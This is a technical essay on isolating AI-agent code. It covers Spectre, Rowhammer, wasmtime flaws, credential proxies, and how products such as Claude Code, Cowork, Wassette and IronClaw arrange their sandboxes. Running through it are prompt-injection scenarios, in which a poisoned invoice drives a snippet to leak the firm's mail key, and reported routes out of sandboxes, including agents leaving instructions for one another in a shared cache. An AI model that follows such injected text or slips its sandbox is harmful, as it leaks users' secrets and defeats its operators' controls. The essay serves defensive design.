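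A hostile guest can also train the processor to guess wrongly while it runs the host or another guest, so that the victim leaks its own data. Swivel offers two responses:

- The randomised version puts each sandbox at an unpredictable address and clears the processor's record of past jumps whenever control enters or leaves a sandbox. This makes the attack harder but still possible.
- The deterministic version is designed to block the attack completely. Its software-only form replaces every conditional branch with a kind of jump whose record it can clear.

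Disselkoen and colleagues assume that the compiler, runtime and operating system are correct. Their guarantee covers the processor's predictions about branches, jumps and function returns, so it doesn't refute what the V8 engineers said about out-of-date values. Their work is still the strongest software response to the V8 engineers because it blocks whole classes of attack.

### Coarse clocks

Spectre depends on measuring tiny differences in time, so browsers made their clocks less precise. This slows the leak but doesn't stop it, because McIlroy and colleagues showed that a program can amplify the difference until any clock can measure it. If each repetition adds 5 nanoseconds, the program needs about 200,000 repetitions for a clock that ticks once a millisecond.

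Removing the clock may not help either, because a guest that can contact an outside server can use that server's clock. Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) say in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* that nothing can prevent this while such connections are allowed. In the invoice agent, even an exchange-rate lookup might serve as a clock.

### Cloudflare's suspicious workers

Cloudflare Workers runs programs from thousands of customers in one process and relies on V8 to keep them apart. Cloudflare froze the clocks while a program was computing and banned shared memory and multiple threads. Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues still leaked 120 bits an hour (*Dynamic Process Isolation*, 2021), enough to read a 256-bit key in just over two hours.

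Schwarzl and colleagues proposed a detector that uses the processor's counts of events such as branches. If a program's counts resemble those of an attack, Cloudflare moves the program to a separate process. The detector falsely flagged 0.61% of ordinary programs, and a false alarm only makes the program slower. They claimed at the time that this approach was statistically as secure as giving every program its own process.

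The 2026 study disproved this claim. Its attack ran on Cloudflare's production system and read a login token from a victim program that the researchers had set up. It leaked up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate, with about 99% accuracy. At that speed, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds, plus the time needed to find the key in memory. Roughly two of the bits would be wrong and need correcting. The researchers chose to measure during quiet hours, and the attack was slower on busy machines.

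The detector failed partly because it moved a program only after its current run had ended, and the attack could keep one run going for hours. The attack's network traffic also made its counts look ordinary. Schwarzl and Pedersen report in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that Cloudflare has since fixed the weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

One of the fixes uses memory protection keys, a processor feature that blocks a thread from memory labelled with a key it doesn't hold. Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* that only about 12 keys are available. Assigning them at random would stop about 92% of stray reads. Cloudflare instead rotates the keys so that no two sandboxes within 32 GiB of each other have the same one. This stops every stray read within that distance, but a read from further away could still succeed. A guest that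 could run arbitrary machine code could also turn the keys off, so V8 still has to confine it.

With these keys, Cloudflare no longer relies on software alone to enforce its sandbox. Schwarzl and colleagues conclude that hardware enforcement is necessary. This is directly relevant to agents because Cloudflare now offers V8 sandboxes for code written by AI models, according to *Cloudflare Says Containers Are Too Slow for AI Agent Sandboxing*.

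### Which defences restore the guarantee

A fence, the first defence in the table, is an instruction that makes the processor wait instead of speculatively executing later instructions. The overheads come from different programs and machines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Defence | Measured cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fence at every branch in V8 | 2.8 times the running time | stops wrong guesses about branches only |
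| Masked array indexes in V8 | 10% slower | protects array accesses only |
| Masks for other safety checks in V8 | 19% slower | stops wrong guesses about branches only |
| Swivel, randomised | up to 10.3% slower | confines the guest's own guesses, hinders attacks on the host |
| Swivel, deterministic, software only | 47.3% slower on average | blocks the three kinds of guess it covers |
| Swivel, deterministic, with Intel features | 96.3% slower on average | same |
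| Coarse clocks | no figure | slows the leak |
| Cloudflare's detector, 2021 | 2% slower | slowed the leak until attackers evaded it |
| Separate process for every Cloudflare program | 8 times the processor time and 2–5 times the memory for typical programs | removes other customers' data from the guest's address space |

Only deterministic Swivel and separate processes come close to restoring the original guarantee. Swivel is better when thousands of guests must share a process, provided the operator can accept the slowdown and the risk from processor speculation it doesn't cover.

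Separate processes also have limits. Some processors checked permissions too late, which let programs read the kernel's memory. Newer processors have fixed this flaw, known as Meltdown. Disselkoen and colleagues warn that one process can still influence the predictions a processor makes for another, so the operating system and hardware need their own defences. Chrome also assigns processes by site, so pages at two google.com addresses may share one. *Spook.js*, by Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues, describes an attack on Chrome's strict site isolation.

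Recent processors are still vulnerable. The 2026 attack worked on two generations of AMD server processors. Schwarzl and colleagues also cite attacks from 2025 that read sensitive data from Safari and Chrome on Apple's M2 and M3 chips. Those attacks exploited the processor's predictions of the addresses or values of data in memory. A mask might not help against such attacks, because if the processor mispredicts the array's length, the mask will be wrong too. In 2022, another attack stole login tokens from WebAssembly applications in Firefox.

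### Rowhammer

Rowhammer corrupts data instead of exposing it. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in closely packed rows. Repeatedly reading some rows can flip bits in a neighbouring row, even though no instruction wrote to it. A flipped bit could change a permission or an address that the sandbox relies on, and no software check would detect the change as it happened.

Gruss, Maurice and Mangard caused Rowhammer bit flips from JavaScript in 2016, without supplying any machine code. *Walma* (2026), a paper on memory corruption in WebAssembly, cites a later version of the attack on AMD's Zen processors. Separate processes offer less protection against Rowhammer than against Spectre, because their data can be in neighbouring rows of the same memory chip. Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits, but not every combination.

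### Where to keep the mail key

If the invoice snippet shares the harness's process, a successful Spectre attack could expose the mail key and other data in the process, even data that isn't in use. That data may include the key for the model provider, the text of invoices that `read_invoice` would refuse to return, and other clerks' conversations.

The snippet would still have to get the secret out. It can mail only the accounts department, so the attacker who wrote the poisoned invoice would need another channel, such as the timing of exchange-rate lookups. An attacker who had the key could send mail from any computer until the firm replaced the key, and the harness's checks would not apply.

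The firm could move either the key or the snippet to another process:

| Arrangement | What the snippet could read through Spectre |
|---|---|
| Key and snippet both in the harness | the mail key and everything else in the harness |
| Key in a separate process | everything in the harness except the mail key |
| Snippet in a separate process | only what the harness put in that process |

Credential proxies limit the damage from a leak by moving the key to a separate process, but that process must then check the recipients itself. Other secrets in the harness remain exposed, including any password it uses to contact the new process.

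Moving the snippet into a separate process protects more, provided that process starts without copies of the harness's secrets. Chromium's *Untrusted code mitigations* recommends this separation for untrusted JavaScript and WebAssembly, and the overhead of switching between processes is negligible for an agent with one user. The firm could also keep the mail key on another machine, so that the key and the snippet don't share a processor or memory chips.

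A Spectre attack needs carefully tuned code, so an ordinary coding mistake is very unlikely to produce one. Human researchers designed the attacks described here, so these experiments don't show whether current models could design them.

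## How deployed agent sandboxes are arranged

Moving the mail key to another process is one of several design decisions in a sandbox. Two firms using the same interpreter could get very different protection, depending on what they run inside it, which host functions they offer and how long each permission lasts.

### The whole agent or only its code

Willison (2026) describes an "external sandbox" pattern, developed with the AI research lab Prime Radiant, in which the agent runs outside the sandbox and the code it writes runs inside. Willison released three sandbox servers that accept the same requests on the user's machine. The user configures a coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code, to send its code to one of them. An optional proxy limits which hosts the code can contact, and the user can change these limits while the sandbox is running.

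This arrangement keeps the conversation and the model provider's key away from the code. It protects the machine only if the agent has no other way to run code there. Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette*, which presents a sandbox for agents' tools, demonstrates a way around a similar problem. The user turns off GitHub Copilot's built-in fetch and browser tools before loading a sandboxed tool for fetching web pages, so Copilot has to use the sandboxed one.

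Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a process outside its sandbox that decides for each command whether the sandbox applies, so an injected instruction or a careless click can result in a command running unconfined. Putting the whole agent inside the sandbox closes that gap. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, explains that Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, originally ran the agent loop and its code together in a virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant exceptions.

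Cowork's agent loop first ran inside the virtual machine, so the agent couldn't tell the user what was wrong if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can reach. Anthropic also moved local tool servers outside, where they run like any other program the user installs. The model can still call those servers, so each one needs the same care as a host function.

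A sandbox around the whole agent doesn't separate the things inside it from each other. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tried 16 attacks on each of four extensible agents. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a container, prevented theft of stored credentials and changes to the agent's configuration, but 11 attacks still succeeded. In one, a user obtained data from another user's session, which ran in the same container.

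### One sandbox per session, tool or call

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a container that lasts for one session. The model can build on files from earlier steps, but a poisoned file can also affect later ones.

Wassette runs each tool as a separate WebAssembly program. Agents call the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Every tool starts without permissions. If the user lets a fetch tool contact a website, a grammar checker doesn't gain the same access.

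NEAR AI's *IronClaw*, a personal assistant inspired by OpenClaw, compiles a tool once, when the user installs it, and creates a new instance of it for each call. If an instance crashes, IronClaw discards it. These details come from versions 0.4.0 and 0.22.0, and NEAR AI has since introduced a separate runtime called Reborn.

A fresh instance for each call suits the library that reads scanned invoices, because one malicious file then can't affect the next.

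NEAR AI also lists fresh instances as its defence against side channels. Fresh instances remove data left over from earlier calls, but they don't prevent Spectre attacks, because each instance still shares the host's address space.

### General and narrow host functions

IronClaw offers its tools six host functions. A tool can write to a log and get the time without permission. It needs permission to read a workspace file, make a web request, call another tool by an alias, or check whether a named secret exists. For web requests, the tool chooses the address, headers and contents, and IronClaw checks the address against a list of permitted hosts and paths.

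A general function like this works with thousands of services without new code, but it often allows much more than the task needs. Even a request that only fetches a page can carry data out, because a 256-bit key fits into 43 characters of a web address. Limiting which domains the agent can reach helps only if the attacker can't receive data through any of them. Anthropic now treats permitting a domain as granting every function available there, after finding that one service accepted uploads to an outsider's account.

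The invoice harness could offer any of these functions:

| Host function | What a hostile snippet could do |
|---|---|
| `fetch(address)`, any address | send everything it has read to any server |
| `fetch(address)`, mail provider only | use any service the provider offers, including mail to strangers if the host adds the firm's key |
| `send_mail(text)`, accounts department only | send accounts a confidential invoice or a fraudulent request |
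| `send_total(pence)`, accounts department only | send accounts a wrong number |

The narrowest functions are the safest, but a developer has to write a new one for each kind of task. This is little work for an agent that only handles invoices, but a general assistant would need far too many functions.

As a compromise, Wassette asks the user to approve each domain when a tool needs it. This depends on the user's attention, but Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each as the number grew. Microsoft also mentions that users sometimes need to prompt the model with a message such as "please fix the permission errors", which encourages it to ask for more access.

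A good list of host functions also doesn't help with actions that bypass it. Seven of the 12 attacks that applied to IronClaw succeeded, including an arbitrary web fetch and unauthorised messages. Pirch and colleagues explain that its WebAssembly sandbox covers tools the agent calls directly, but not tools the agent reaches through an MCP server. They used the recommended default settings where possible and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Their scenarios don't include attacks on the WebAssembly engine, so the results show gaps around the sandbox but don't measure how well it isolates memory.

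### Credentials outside the sandbox

An agent's code often has to use a service that requires a key. Deno Sandbox, a hosted service that Willison reviewed in February 2026, lets code use a key without being able to read it. The code gets a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it:

```
inside the sandbox    MAIL_KEY = PLACEHOLDER_7f3a
request from guest    send message, key = PLACEHOLDER_7f3a
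request from proxy    send message, key = (the real key)
```

The proxy replaces the placeholder with the key only in requests to hosts that the developer has linked to that key, so sending the placeholder to an attacker's server doesn't reveal the key. Cloudflare can do without a placeholder by having the developer write a short handler for each host, which runs outside the sandbox and adds the secret to outgoing requests. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt a request before changing it. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) lists this decryption among the service's features.

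Some credentials still have to be inside the sandbox. OpenAI advises developers to keep third-party keys outside the agent's environment, but the agent's code can read a key that only permits connecting the environment to OpenAI. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token that has fewer permissions and lasts for one session. Revoking the token doesn't affect the user's own login.

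A proxy keeps the key secret, but it can still be a confused deputy. If it adds the firm's key to every request to the mail provider, a hostile snippet can email anyone for as long as it runs, so the proxy must also check the recipient.

A service might also repeat the key in its reply, such as in an error message. IronClaw therefore scans replies for secrets before passing them to the tool, though a scan for known text could miss a key in another encoding. IronClaw adds credentials in the same host program that runs the WebAssembly, so a tool that escapes the sandbox might find them there. Adding them in a proxy that runs as a separate process avoids this.

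### When authority ends

Agents often keep permissions after finishing the work that required them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that withdraws a coding agent's permissions when the agent no longer needs them.

In one example, an agent adds a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts with access to one source file and its tests, then finds that a second file needs changing and asks for access. PORTICO compares the request with rules written before the task began. If a rule matches, PORTICO issues a handle, an opaque reference that permits specific actions on that file. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and refuses any later attempt to use it. The model can't extend the permission by claiming to have more work, because PORTICO responds only to trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO ran.

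Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same handles at the same points but never cancelled them. Agents completed the task equally often with both. PORTICO refused all 10 of the agents' later attempts to reread a file and all six scripted attempts to write through an old handle, while the other version allowed every attempt. These tests confirm that cancellation works as designed, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse old access.

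Expiring permissions also prevented agents from finishing some tasks. On a set of bounded coding tasks, agents finished 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. Some runs failed because a handle covered too little or the rules had no option for access the agent needed. When agents couldn't request more than their initial permissions, they completed 21% of the runs.

Cancelling a permission doesn't erase what the agent has already read, so the text of a confidential invoice, for example, stays in the prompt. If the harness holds messages in an outbox, it should check the permission again just before delivery. PORTICO, like Progent, works only if every action goes through it.

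### Limits, resets and what other programs read

IronClaw limits the processing, time and memory each call can use, with a default memory limit of 10 MB. It also caps the number of requests a tool can make. A tool may write at most 1,000 log entries of 4 KB each per call, or about 4 MB, because logs are stored outside the sandbox and could otherwise fill the disk.

Replacing the sandbox removes only what was stored inside it. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction can end up in an agent's saved memory or in a project file, which the agent reloads the next time it starts. Resetting the invoice agent therefore means discarding the interpreter, the conversation and any notes.

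Files that leave the sandbox can also cause harm when another program acts on them. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Those settings could define a command to run automatically, so a malicious project could execute code as soon as a developer opened it. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent. An agent that can write to a project folder could leave a similar file for another program to act on.

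Agents can influence each other in the same way. Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, describes agents in separate sandboxes that left each other instructions in a shared package cache. One precaution is to pass on structured facts instead of free text, as CaMeL does when it accepts only a number. But Anthropic warns against trusting an agent's output more than the data it came from.

### Where Anthropic adds enforced separation

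All three Anthropic products rely on barriers that the operating system or hardware helps to enforce:

| Product | Barrier | Access for the model's code |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | temporary files for one session |
| Claude Code | operating-system sandbox: Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | can read files, can write only in the workspace, no network by default |
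| Claude Cowork | virtual machine with its own Linux kernel | folders that the user shares |

gVisor is itself partly a software sandbox. It handles a container's requests with a substitute kernel written in a memory-safe language, so the guest has little direct contact with the real one. But it runs in its own process, separate from the host's other programs.

These choices show what a major developer is willing to rely on. They don't show that software alone would have failed, because Anthropic didn't report testing it. Anthropic says that virtual machines, gVisor and Linux's system-call filter had withstood skilled attackers for years before it used them. They held up in its products, while a network proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. This is a reason for caution about any new component, including an interpreter written for agents, but a weaker reason for caution about a widely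 used WebAssembly engine.

Enforced separation also made Claude Code more convenient. With the operating-system sandbox, the agent could work without asking about every command, and permission requests fell by 84%. Anthropic has released this sandbox as open source, and it can confine any process, so a developer who already runs code snippets in an interpreter could run the interpreter inside it.

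The security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers could detect that Cowork's virtual machine was running, but not what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### The case for software alone

An interpreter inside the harness starts almost instantly. Pydantic claimed, in a description Willison quotes, that Monty starts in single-digit microseconds. But Monty keeps most of the start-up time it saves over containers when it runs in a worker process, as Pydantic's later figures show.

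Software isolation also lets a server run more guests at once. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes it as lighter than containers or virtual machines, but gives no measurements. Cloudflare's figures for the extra memory that separate processes would need are better evidence.

NVIDIA proposes running the model's Python in the user's browser, using Python compiled to WebAssembly, to save server capacity. This protects the server and isolates users from one another. The isolation isn't purely software-enforced, because modern browsers also put websites in separate processes. The model's code may share a page with the application, so that page shouldn't hold data or a login that the code could misuse.

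The best argument for software isolation is that it works where other barriers aren't available. When Willison asked a Claude model to test a sandbox based on virtual machines, the model was already running inside a virtual machine that couldn't start another, so it had to run the tests on GitHub's servers. Wassette is a single program that needs no other software installed. By contrast, the agent Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, and Pirch and colleagues report that its developers leave it off by default to stay compatible with Windows and macOS. A weaker sandbox that is always on may protect those users better.

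### The invoice agent rebuilt

The firm can now rebuild its agent so that the model and harness stay outside the sandbox and the snippet runs in a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Each request from the clerk gets a new sandbox, which keeps the snippet's variables until the request ends. The library that reads scanned invoices runs in a separate sandbox, which starts a fresh instance for each file and has no access to host functions.

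The harness creates this object for each request and gives the snippet access to its two methods only:

```python
class InvoiceRequest:
    def __init__(self, month):
        self.allowed = set(invoice_numbers(month))
        self.may_send = True

    def read_invoice(self, number):
        if number not in self.allowed:
            raise Denied
        return invoice_text(number)

    def send_total(self, pence):
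        if not self.may_send or type(pence) is not int:
            raise Denied
        if not 0 <= pence <= 100_000_000:
            raise Denied
        self.may_send = False
        mail_service.send_total(pence)
```

The snippet can't choose a recipient or write any text in the message. Its permission to send ends just before the message goes out, so a second call fails even if the first is still in progress. The harness also limits the snippet's time, memory and host calls, and discards the sandbox after an error.

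Even when every part of the sandbox works, a fully hostile snippet can still read all of this month's invoices and send the accounts department one false total. That total, capped at £1 million, can carry about 27 bits of information, but only to the accounts department. The snippet can also waste its allotted time.

The most useful channel it still has is the text it returns to the model. That text could contain an injected instruction, or lead the model to tell the clerk that a supplier has changed its bank details. The model has no other tools, so the instruction can affect only the model's later snippets and its answer. The harness should display the answer as plain text, because an application that automatically loads images linked in the answer could send invoice data to an attacker's server.

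The outcome is much worse if the snippet escapes through flaws in the interpreter and the WebAssembly engine. The last column of this table assumes that a separate mail process holds the key and runs under an account whose files and memory the harness can't read. That process sends only totals, and only to the accounts department.

| | Sandbox holds | Snippet escapes, key in the harness | Snippet escapes, key in the mail process |
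|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | one false total | any message to anyone | false totals to accounts |
| Invoices | this month's | all that the harness's account can read | all that the harness's account can read |
| Network | no access | all that the account can reach | all that the account can reach |
| Conversation | can add misleading output | can read and change everything | can read and change everything |

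As with Spectre, moving the snippet to a separate process protects more than moving the key. The firm could run the WebAssembly engine in its own process, under an account with no network access and no permission to read the firm's files. An escaped snippet would then need to exploit another flaw, either in the operating system or in how the harness handles its requests. A microcontroller without memory protection can't isolate the snippet or the key in a separate process, so the middle column describes the consequences of an escape there.

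## What vulnerability records show

A snippet would need a flaw in the Python interpreter and another in the WebAssembly engine to break out of the rebuilt invoice agent. When someone finds such a flaw, the developers usually publish an advisory that describes it, lists the affected versions and rates its severity from 0 to 10. These advisories, along with developers' explanations for abandoning a sandbox, are the main public evidence of how sandboxes fail in practice.

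### Languages with the dangerous parts removed

Python used to include a sandbox module called rexec, which ran code with a reduced set of built-in functions and a restricted version of `import`. Python 2.2 changed how classes work, which gave code new ways to reach the functions that rexec withheld. The Python developers disabled the module in version 2.3, in 2003, because it had known holes that they couldn't readily fix. Python 3 doesn't include it.

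Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, spent about three years on another attempt, pysandbox, and abandoned it in 2013 as "broken by design". People kept finding ways to escape the sandbox, and its protections made ordinary programming difficult. For example, a program couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary. Stinner concluded that the sandbox should go around the whole Python process instead of inside it.

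Java had a more ambitious design. Its Security Manager allowed web pages to run small programs from strangers alongside Java's trusted libraries. From 1998 it relied on stack inspection. The stack is the runtime's list of methods that have started and not yet finished, each called by the one below it. Suppose a Java version of the invoice snippet asks a spreadsheet library to load `mail.key`:

```
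open file "mail.key"    Java's own library     may open any file
load spreadsheet        spreadsheet library    may open any file
main                    the snippet            may open no files
```

The check works down the list and refuses the request because the snippet at the bottom has no permission to open files. This prevents the problem Hardy described in the compiler at Tymshare, since the snippet can't use the library's authority.

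Sometimes a library had to use its own authority for an untrusted caller, such as to read a font file before drawing text. It could mark that step as privileged, and the check then ignored the library's callers. Each privileged step had to be safe for any caller, and some weren't. In 2012 and 2013, attackers repeatedly found trusted classes that looked up and ran other methods on a caller's behalf, and used them to switch off the Security Manager.

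Stack inspection also misses the influence of code that has already finished. If the snippet returns a file name and the harness opens that file later, the snippet is no longer on the stack, so the check passes.

Java's developers deprecated the Security Manager in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in 2025. They did this partly because of security holes, but also because browsers had stopped running Java programs, few server applications used the feature, and over 1,000 library methods had to contain permission checks.

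The JavaScript library vm2 ran untrusted guest code inside Node.js and was meant to wrap every object that passed between guest and host. If it missed one, such as an error object that the host had created, the guest could use that object to reach the host's functions. After a series of critical escapes in 2023, vm2's maintainer, Patrik Šimek, discontinued it and directed users to isolated-vm, which gives the guest its own heap. Šimek later revived vm2 and had to fix another critical escape in January 2026.

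### Many routes to the same authority

In all four systems, untrusted code shared a runtime with objects that had more authority than it did. Reflection lets a program move from one object to another, so there are many routes to any powerful function, and a filter has to block all of them.

Even a careful developer is likely to miss one. Suppose there are 100 routes to the mail key, and the developer has an independent 99% chance of blocking each. The chance of blocking them all is

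0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the filter would probably have a hole. A new version of the language can also add routes, as Python 2.2 did.

Building an interpreter from nothing avoids this problem, though memory errors like the one behind Monty's escape can be just as damaging.

### The same fault in agent frameworks

The smolagents interpreter works on ordinary Python objects, so it has to restrict which attributes a snippet may use. In 2025 the security company JFrog reported that this restriction was incomplete. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, a snippet could escape the sandbox through attributes that Python reserves for its own internals. An attacker first had to use prompt injection to get the model to write such a snippet.

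Hugging Face fixed the gap in version 1.21.0, and recommends a container or a remote service for stronger isolation.

PraisonAI, another framework for building agents, had two blocklists for the same job. The list for code that ran directly in the harness's process banned more than 30 attribute names, while the list for code in a separate process banned only 11, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-486* (2026). The shorter list omitted several names that lead to the interpreter's records of running functions, and from there to the full set of built-in functions. Users got the shorter list by default, because the default setting, called "sandbox", ran code in the separate process.

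The separate process kept escaped code out of the harness's memory, but the code could still read the user's files and contact any server, because the process ran under the same account with the same network access. PraisonAI fixed the flaw in version 1.5.115. The person who reported it had suggested using one shared list and banning every attribute that starts with an underscore. The underscore rule is the better suggestion because it covers names nobody has thought of yet, but dangerous attributes with ordinary names would still need individual entries.

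### Wasmtime's release of 9 April 2026

Wasmtime is a much stronger test of software sandboxing. Its developers designed it to contain hostile programs, wrote it in Rust and test it continuously. On 9 April 2026 they fixed 12 flaws, three times as many as they had announced in all of 2025. The Bytecode Alliance, which maintains Wasmtime, reports in *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) that its own team found 11 of the 12 with language models.

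The team's agents examined the compilers and the parts of the runtime that use `unsafe` Rust. The system then tried to produce a working demonstration of each suspected bug to filter out false alarms. The search lasted three weeks, but discoveries slowed after the first week and stopped after the second.

| Part of wasmtime | Flaws | Severity | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winch compiler | 4 | 1 critical, 2 moderate, 1 low | guest reaches memory outside its sandbox; wrong result from growing a table; host crashes; host data leaks |
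| Cranelift compiler | 2 | 1 critical, 1 moderate | guest reads and writes host memory; host crashes |
| Passing strings between WebAssembly components | 3 | moderate | host reads or writes out of bounds, or crashes |
| Passing sets of flags between host and guest | 1 | moderate | host crashes |
| Memory reuse | 1 | low | one guest's data leaks to another |
| Fault in version 43.0.0 only, reported by a user | 1 | low | unrelated to the search |

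Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on 64-bit x86, the combination that production systems have mostly used. The Winch flaw affected only hosts that had chosen that newer, faster compiler over the default, and guard pages did not prevent it. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34987* reports a working demonstration on 64-bit ARM and a theoretical risk on x86.

The Cranelift flaw affected only 64-bit ARM. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the advisory, compiled code could check one address and then access a different one. The flaw required a guest with 64-bit memory, which wasmtime allows by default, and a host with the Spectre defences turned off, which are on by default. A host that doesn't rely on hardware faults to catch bad accesses loses those defences automatically. That would include a host on bare hardware with no operating system to report such faults, where people most need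 software isolation.

The effect of one of the moderate flaws also depended on configuration. A guest could make the host write text at addresses up to 4 GiB from the start of the guest's memory. By default those addresses are unmapped, so the process crashes. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1364* warns that if the host reserves less space and removes the guard pages, the write could corrupt the host's data or another guest's.

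### A proof of an older compiler

The critical Cranelift flaw was in lowering, the stage that researchers had formally verified. Version 32.0.0 introduced the bug by changing the lowering rules, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to match. Once the team updated it, the verification tool flagged the bug that the language models had found.

The verification method therefore worked, but the proof no longer applied to the compiler that people were using. The Bytecode Alliance plans to verify every change to the rules automatically, which seems practical given how fast Arrival is. Proofs about Linux's eBPF verifier also go out of date as its code changes. The Alliance lists "Cranelift code generator has been formally verified" among its safeguards, but this overstates what was proved, because the proofs leave out most of the compiler's other stages.

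Ordinary testing had gaps too. Wasmtime's developers rely on fuzzing, which runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs, but Google's fuzzing service has no 64-bit ARM machines. The string tests checked that valid strings arrived correctly but didn't generate invalid ones. The Alliance thinks a test with invalid strings could have found all three string flaws. The models' success is therefore partly due to gaps in earlier testing.

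### From May to December 2026

More flaws soon followed, including a high-severity one whose fix Crichton (2026) announced in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*. It let a guest erase the contents of files it had permission only to read, if the host had also let it modify the directory.

In October the developers fixed two critical flaws in Cranelift, each with a score of 9.9. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) explains that one affects all processor types, but only in unpatched releases before version 43. When compiling an unusually large function, Cranelift could run out of numbers for intermediate values and confuse one value with another. The other flaw affects only 64-bit ARM, where a program with a very large table of jump destinations could jump to the wrong code. Hosts with April's ARM fix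 were still vulnerable to this second flaw.

On 4 December the developers fixed another critical flaw, in how Cranelift handles extremely long jumps. OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) gives the flaw's score as 9.8.

The October ARM flaw was already in the versions the developers released in April, and OffSeq lists the December flaw as affecting them too. The April search therefore stopped finding flaws while at least one critical flaw remained in the compiler it had focused on. A search that finds nothing new has reached the limits of its model and instructions, and a different search may still find more.

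To exploit either October flaw, an attacker has to get the host to compile a WebAssembly program that the attacker controls. Companies that run their customers' programs routinely compile untrusted programs, and so does the prototype coding agent that compiles the model's Rust code. The rebuilt invoice agent doesn't, because its Python snippets run in an interpreter that the firm has already compiled. A hostile snippet could misuse that interpreter, but it couldn't give Cranelift a huge function to compile.

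### Classes of fault

The record also covers failures that have nothing to do with the compiler. stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance*, which collects entries from the US National Vulnerability Database, has 42 for wasmtime dated from 2 October to 13 November 2026. They divide roughly as follows, by their main effect:

| Class of fault | Entries | Example in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Guest crashes the host | 15 | a malicious file stops the whole harness |
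| Guest uses more time or memory than allowed | 8 | a snippet keeps running after its fuel should have run out |
| Guest gets past rules on files or network traffic | 8 | a snippet with write access to one folder reads the mail key from another |
| Engine corrupts or misplaces its own data | 5 | usually a crash, but one such fault may allow an escape |
| Harness uses the engine's functions in an unsafe way | 3 | the developer's code triggers the fault |
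| Compiler produces wrong code that may allow an escape | 2 | a snippet reads the harness's memory |
| Host reveals leftover memory | 1 | a guest receives three stray bytes for each file it lists |

More than half of these faults only crash the host or use up its resources. Such a fault is a nuisance on one person's laptop but serious for a company that serves thousands of customers from one process. One of the eight resource faults let guests reset the count of fuel they had used.

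Faults in the rules on files and network traffic can be as bad as a compiler bug. In one case, wasmtime mishandled certain file links, so on macOS and some older Linux systems a guest that could write to one shared folder could read and change any file the host could. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 in RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust software. A perfect compiler wouldn't have prevented it. The rebuilt invoice agent avoids such faults because its snippets get no general functions for files or networks.

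### What the numbers can show

stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance Wasmtime* lists 62 vulnerabilities for 2026 and three for 2025. It would be wrong to conclude that wasmtime became 20 times more dangerous. Some of the bugs had been there for years, and developers found them because they searched harder. By the same reasoning, a sandbox with no advisories may simply have had no one looking.

New features account for some of the increase. Of the 42 faults in the table, 23 affect only version 46 or later. Those versions came out after the April search, so even if it had found every bug in the old code, it would have missed these 23.

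The databases are also inconsistent. The Bytecode Alliance's comparison implies four advisories in 2025, one more than stack.watch has. ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for wasmtime in cargo* lists only four advisories for roughly the same weeks as the 42. The dates can mislead too, since 29 of the 42 have one of two dates, probably because someone filed them in batches. stack.watch gives wasmtime's 2024 flaws an average severity of 0.00, presumably because it counts missing scores as zero.

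Severity scores depend on assumptions about how people use the software. The smolagents flaw scores about 7.6 and the PraisonAI flaw 9.9, though both let a snippet escape filtered Python. Much of the difference comes from the judgment that an attack on smolagents needs a user to do something, while an attack on PraisonAI does not and can damage more than the vulnerable program itself.

A better way to estimate how many flaws remain would be to have two teams search the same version independently and compare their results:

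estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) ÷ flaws found by both

If one team found 10 flaws and the other found 8, with 4 in common, the estimated total would be 20. Together the teams would have found 14, leaving about 6 undiscovered. Two teams with similar models would probably miss the same flaws, so the true number could be higher.

### Whether searching favors defenders or attackers

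The optimistic reading is that model-assisted search will run out of bugs to find. Defenders can search each release before attackers can get it. The Bytecode Alliance now plans to require such a search before any new feature gets wasmtime's highest level of support. April's diminishing returns also suggest that one model with one set of instructions can find only a limited number of bugs. A defender who keeps up with new models could leave few bugs for attackers with the same tools to find.

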